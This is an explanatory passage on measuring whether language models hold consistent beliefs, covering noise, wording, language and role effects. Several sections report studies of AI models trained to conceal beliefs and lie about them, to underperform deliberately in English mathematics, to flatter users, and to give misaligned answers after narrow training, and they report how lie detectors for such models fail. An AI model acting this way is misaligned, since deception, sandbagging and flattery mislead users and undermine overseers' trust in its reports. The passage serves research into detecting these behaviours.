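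The temperature setting controls how random a model's choices are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that repeats are still needed at a temperature of zero, because tiny numerical differences in the computation and unannounced updates to the model can change its answers. A temperature of zero also hides uncertainty, because a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both answer yes every time.

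The correction can also exaggerate agreement. If both questions follow the same reasoning, random variation in that reasoning can push both answers the same way. If we then divide the correlation by the ceiling, we count this shared noise as evidence of a stable link, and the result can even exceed 1.

### Errors that repeats miss

Repeating a question exactly can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that leans towards the first option on a list may give very similar answers each time, then change many of them when someone reverses the list, as Qwen 2.5 7B did on the sexism questionnaire. Jung and colleagues also describe an earlier test of an anxiety questionnaire that used alternative wordings and shuffled options. Only six of the 12 models had acceptable reliability in that test.

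The relevant reliability is usually the correlation between answers to different wordings of the same question. If two questions each have a reliability of 0.9 when repeated exactly but 0.4 when paraphrased, and the effects of wording on the two are unrelated, the realistic ceiling on the correlation between their answers is 0.4.

Grading also adds errors. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study of lying, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then again under pressure, such as from a user who expressed an opinion. They first labelled answers by simple signs, such as whether the model had moved towards the user's opinion. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many apparent cases of flattery were probably chance, because a hint could move answers towards or away from the user's opinion,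 and the first method counted every move towards it as flattery.

Even a modest rate of grading errors can make answers look much less predictable. Suppose a model's answers to two yes-or-no questions always match, half of them are "yes", and a grader misrecords 10% of the answers to each question at random. The correlation between the recorded answers falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With 20% errors, it falls to 0.36. A program that misreads unusually formatted answers can lower the correlation just as much.

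The questions may also be less closely related than the investigator assumed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. They then gave the models tasks that might reveal the belief, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. Their best version acted on the belief in 78% of these tasks. They point out that even a fully coherent model wouldn't reach 100%, because the belief is relevant to the tasks but not necessary for them. A translator could offer both endings.

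One way to find out how loose the connection is would be to tell the model the fact. If a model uses the feminine ending only 80% of the time after reading that the user is a woman, then using it 78% of the time without being told is close to the most anyone could expect.

### Noise or fragments?

Fragmented belief also lowers the average correlation between answers, but it produces a pattern that noise doesn't produce. Suppose an investigator asks six questions about each patient, three in English and three in Spanish. That makes 15 pairs of questions, six within a language and nine across languages.

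| Situation | Question and its repeat | Two questions, same language | Two questions, different languages | Average of the 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view, little noise | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| One view, much noise | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two fragments, little noise | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The noisy model and the fragmented one have the same average, but noise weakens every correlation, including those between a question and its own repeat. Fragmentation instead splits the questions into two blocks, and answers predict each other well within a block but poorly between blocks. Correcting for attenuation sharpens the contrast, giving a cross-language correlation of 0.36/0.40 = 0.90 for the noisy model and 0.12/0.80 = 0.15 for the fragmented one.

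A block pattern could arise without fragmentation if the English questions were about diagnosis and the Spanish ones about treatment. The investigator should therefore ask all six questions in both languages. If an English answer predicts the English answer to a different question better than it predicts the Spanish answer to the same question, language matters more than content.

Fragmentation is still only a possible explanation for the splits found by the study of translated test items and the study that implanted a false law of gravity, because neither ran this full comparison.

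A model's answers can also split by language because it is deliberately underperforming in one language. Cooney and colleagues trained models to do badly on mathematics questions in English and normally in every other language. The scores of such a model would fall into two groups, and an investigator who saw only the scores might conclude that it stored its mathematics separately by language. But in their written reasoning on new mathematics questions, the models discussed deliberately underperforming 94% of the time. They were following a single policy that depended on the question's language, and nothing suggests that their knowledge of mathematics was divided.

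Some answers vary with who appears to be asking. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, 100 times per topic, each time with a description of a different user. To control for noise, they also asked each model about one topic 100 times with the same user description. For 20 of the models, answers were less similar in meaning across users than across repeats for one user.

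When Banyas and colleagues compared the people and organisations that the answers named, only 14 of 25 models varied more across users than in the control, about as many as chance would produce. The control also covered just one user and one topic, the health effects of genetically modified food, so the noise on other topics may differ.

When users asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max gave two kinds of answer. One opened with facts about enforcement and went to users with an average age of 39, while the other opened with facts about geography and went to users with an average age of 21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. These differences don't contradict each other, just as a teacher can explain something differently to a child and an adult while holding one view of it. To find fragments,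 an investigator would have to ask each user's version of the model the same yes-or-no question and see whether the answers conflict.

### A shared style of answering

A model's answers can be highly predictable because of how it responds to questions in general. The simplest example is a model that always says yes, but the habits that distinguish real models are subtler.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires about personality, emotions, values, well-being and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score and looked for dimensions that the scores shared. One dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and the next explained 12.0%. They deliberately kept the models' random variation, which tends to weaken correlations, so noise is unlikely to have created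 the result. However, each score captured only the main dimension on which models differed within that questionnaire, so the 47.1% does not apply to the full set of answers.

Someone who knew a model's score on an empathy questionnaire could therefore predict a good deal about its score on a mindfulness questionnaire. To find out why, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 of the items without seeing any model's answers. Models at one end of what the researchers named the "Pinocchio dimension" tended to agree with statements about inner experience, and models at the other end tended to agree with socially desirable statements. The students' ratings explained only 22% of the differences between items, so much of the dimension remains unexplained.

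On some items, models disagreed much less when asked to answer as a typical human would than when answering without this instruction. A score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the shared dimension. This supports the idea that models differ partly in what they are willing to claim about themselves.

Part of this pattern could come from a model's belief that it has no feelings. A model with that belief should deny feeling dizzy, sad and overwhelmed, and those denials would be coherent. But they would reveal little about its empathy or its ability to manage emotions, which the questionnaires were supposed to measure. A model could prefer agreeable-sounding answers without holding any such belief. Models from the same developer could also score far apart on the dimension, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at −7.5.

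### Playing a part

If a model says that it has never heard of DNA and that species change through natural selection, we might guess that it is playing Charles Darwin. We could then predict its answers about steamships, electricity and the age of the Earth. Those answers might also be coherent, because Darwin's opinions mostly were.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, some real people and some general types. They collected false statements that each character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that light waves travel through an invisible "aether". Then they used truth probes to check whether playing the role made the model represent these statements as closer to true. On their scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

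The simpler methods changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe readings. After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe readings for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote one of these beliefs into the conversation as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were true both in the character's time and now. It often gave up the claim while staying in character.

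More intensive training had a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a short description of each character's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them in 70% of related questions, up from 35% with the simpler training. The probe readings rose by 0.12. A model may therefore move gradually from playing a part to holding a belief, depending on the amount and kind of training.

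In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) criticize the probe evidence because Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the false statements in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored the statements as part of the model's reply, though the model still had not chosen the words.

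Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many failed, particularly when the true and false answers both appeared under the same role. The researchers then ran three tests in which truth conflicted with another property a probe might have learned to detect. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The choices were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

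So a small change in a probe's readings isn't enough to show that a role doesn't change a model's beliefs. The challenges are better evidence, because a model that gives up a claim after one mild objection wasn't relying on it much. The two measures agree to some extent, since the model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe readings, but the correlation was only 0.21.

Hopkins and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's beliefs change with its role. While playing a company spokesman, a model might accept that faulty packaging caused a product recall. Its answers would then fit together within the role but conflict with what it says elsewhere, so Norby's objection to fragmentation applies directly to this case.

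### Opinions that go together in the text

Language models seem very good at learning the packages of opinions that Converse described. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, had 272 Taiwanese students complete seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student, repeating this for each of the seven questionnaires.

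Larger models reproduced the pattern of links between the students' traits and exaggerated it. Qwen 2.5 14B scored about 1.5 on a scale where 1 means the links are as strong as the students'. Some of this exaggeration might only be apparent, because people sometimes answer carelessly, which weakens the correlations between their answers. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found that model-generated answers to items on one trait agreed with each other more than people's did, averaging 0.87 against 0.75 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. After correcting the human data for this weakening, known as attenuation, it found almost no exaggeration left.

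Hsu and colleagues made the same kind of correction and still found that the links in their larger models were 1.2 to 1.4 times as strong as the students'. If they are right, these models portray people as more typical than they are, for example by making lonely students more reliably anxious and dissatisfied than lonely students really are.

The model could produce this pattern without having any of these feelings or opinions, because it was imitating a different student each time and had learned which answers usually go together. If a model learned its own stated opinions in the same way, one opinion could predict another even though neither was a reason for the other.

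The patterns inside the models are less clear. Hsu and colleagues found a direction in the activations for each trait, then checked whether traits that go together in people had similar directions. The match with the human pattern was 0.66 for the version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained to follow instructions, but 0.13 for the version without that training. Yet both versions exaggerated the links between traits in their answers. Either the answers don't depend on these directions, or the method can't find them in the version without instruction training.

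### A lie detector built from unrelated questions

Answers can predict one another even when the questions are unrelated. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used this to detect lies. After a model made a statement, they asked it 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation after each. Some concerned lying, some were factual, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A simple statistical program used the answers to estimate whether the statement had been a lie.

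They trained the program on GPT-3.5, using prompts that told it to lie or be honest. On new topics, the program's concordance index was above 0.99, so it almost always ranked lies above honest answers. It also worked on several other models, including some trained to lie. It scored 0.76 when GPT-3.5 lied to achieve a goal, such as selling a dog with health problems. When the model merely agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the program scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the chosen words raised that score to 0.74.

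The unrelated answers and the lie seem to have shared a disposition that the conversation had created. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the detector's output closely followed how likely the model was to lie again, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.96. The detector gave false alarms when a prompt told the model to lie but the model hadn't yet done so, and it missed lies when the model had lied but was then told to be truthful from then on. In a related result from 2024, Ward and colleagues found that in some settings a model's truthfulness mirrored that of its earlier replies in the conversation.

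Later tests have been less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues retrained the detector separately for each model they studied and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers. The median was 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50, the same as guessing, on models trained to conceal something specific, such as their belief about the user's gender. The concordance index fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so the detector's scores still carried a little information, but the cutoff for calling an answer a lie no longer worked.

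The detector also did little better than chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt, rather than training, to make a model hide its belief about the user's gender, so training wasn't the main reason for its poor performance. A model that conceals one thing and is otherwise honest may have no general disposition to lie that its answers to unrelated questions would reveal. This can't be the full explanation, since the 2023 detector scored 0.98 on models told to lie about a single topic.

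Hopkins and colleagues had similar trouble with a different design, in which they trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. On the kinds of lie included in training, the concordance index rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. Training on false denials of one ability helped the models detect deliberately bad chess moves, while training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The models had apparently learned to recognize particular situations.

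### Narrow training, broad effects

Training can link unrelated answers more durably than a prompt can. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it give harmful or hostile answers on quite different subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

Sturgeon and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice. Three models gave no misaligned answers to a set of open-ended questions before the training, but gave them 6% to 13% of the time afterwards. The truth probes' readings also changed, most of all for statements unrelated to medicine that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. In Llama 3.3 70B, readings for false statements of this kind rose by 0.28 on the probe scale. Readings for neutral subjects barely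 changed. When challenged, the model defended harmful falsehoods 56% of the time and ordinary truths 35% of the time. It reasoned from the harmful falsehoods when answering 82% of related questions.

This makes answers to one question predictive of answers to another across a group of models, but less than one might expect. Suppose half the models have had such training and give a misaligned answer 10% of the time, while the rest never do.

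| What an observer has seen | Chance that the model had the training | Chance that its next answer is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5% |
| One misaligned answer | 100% | 10% |
| One normal answer | 47% | 4.7% |

A single bad answer is enough to identify the model's history with certainty, but the model's next answer is still hard to guess. An investigator who measured only the correlation between answers could easily miss the connection.

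It is less clear whether the connection is a belief. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the training changes a model's worldview, whereas ordinary role-play selects a character the model already contains. The trained model defends false claims and reasons from them, which supports this suggestion. But the new answers could share something more like an attitude, such as a readiness to say whatever is harmful, and nobody has shown that they are logically consistent with each other.

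### A test that separates the explanations

Suppose an investigator gives a model inspection reports on 200 bridges and wants to know whether it forms a view of each bridge's safety. The investigator could ask whether the council should close the bridge, whether an insurer should charge more to cover it, and whether a heavy bus should take another route. The investigator should decide in advance how each answer ought to depend on the bridge's safety, and reverse the wording of half the questions so that a habit of saying yes can't make the answers agree.

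The investigator should next ask each question several times in separate conversations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* suggests between five and 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary. With ten runs, the investigator can average the first five and the last five, then correlate the two averages across bridges. If the correlation is 0.6, the average of all ten has a reliability of 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* describes this procedure for predictions of brain activity, where noise causes the same difficulty. The investigator should then repeat the process with paraphrased questions and shuffled options.

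Control questions, such as whether the river below is clean or whether the town has good schools, use the same reports and format but don't depend on whether the bridge is safe. If a gloomy report makes the model answer everything pessimistically, its answer about closing the bridge will predict its answer about the schools.

All of these questions also need to appear in varied contexts, such as another language, a different described user, or a role. The results to look for are:

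| Explanation | Exact repeats agree? | Paraphrases agree? | Related questions agree within a context? | Control questions agree with them? | Same question agrees across contexts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sensitivity to wording | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| General reaction to the report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fragment or role tied to the context | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
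| One view of the bridge's safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Real results will have more than one cause, so the investigator should measure how much the related answers improve a prediction after taking the control answers into account. The investigator should also hold out part of the data until the end, because a rule that only describes the answers it was fitted to will predict new ones badly. For example, the investigator can fit a rule using 150 bridges and some of the questions, use it to predict answers to new questions about the other 50 bridges, and compare its accuracy with both a simple baseline and the noise ceiling.

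A model that answers from one fragment of its beliefs and a model that is playing a role can't be told apart by these results. Challenging the model's answers, or attaching a penalty to wrong ones, may distinguish the two, because a model that is only playing a role often drops it under that pressure.

Learned associations are harder to rule out, because they can produce the same results as a single view. If most reports on old bridges recommend both closure and higher premiums, a model could link the two without considering safety. The investigator can include cases where the usual signs conflict, such as a very old bridge that engineers have just rebuilt. The investigator can also change one sentence in a report to state that inspectors have found a crack in the main beam, then ask all the questions again. The answers about closure, insurance and the bus should change, while the answer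 about the schools should stay the same.
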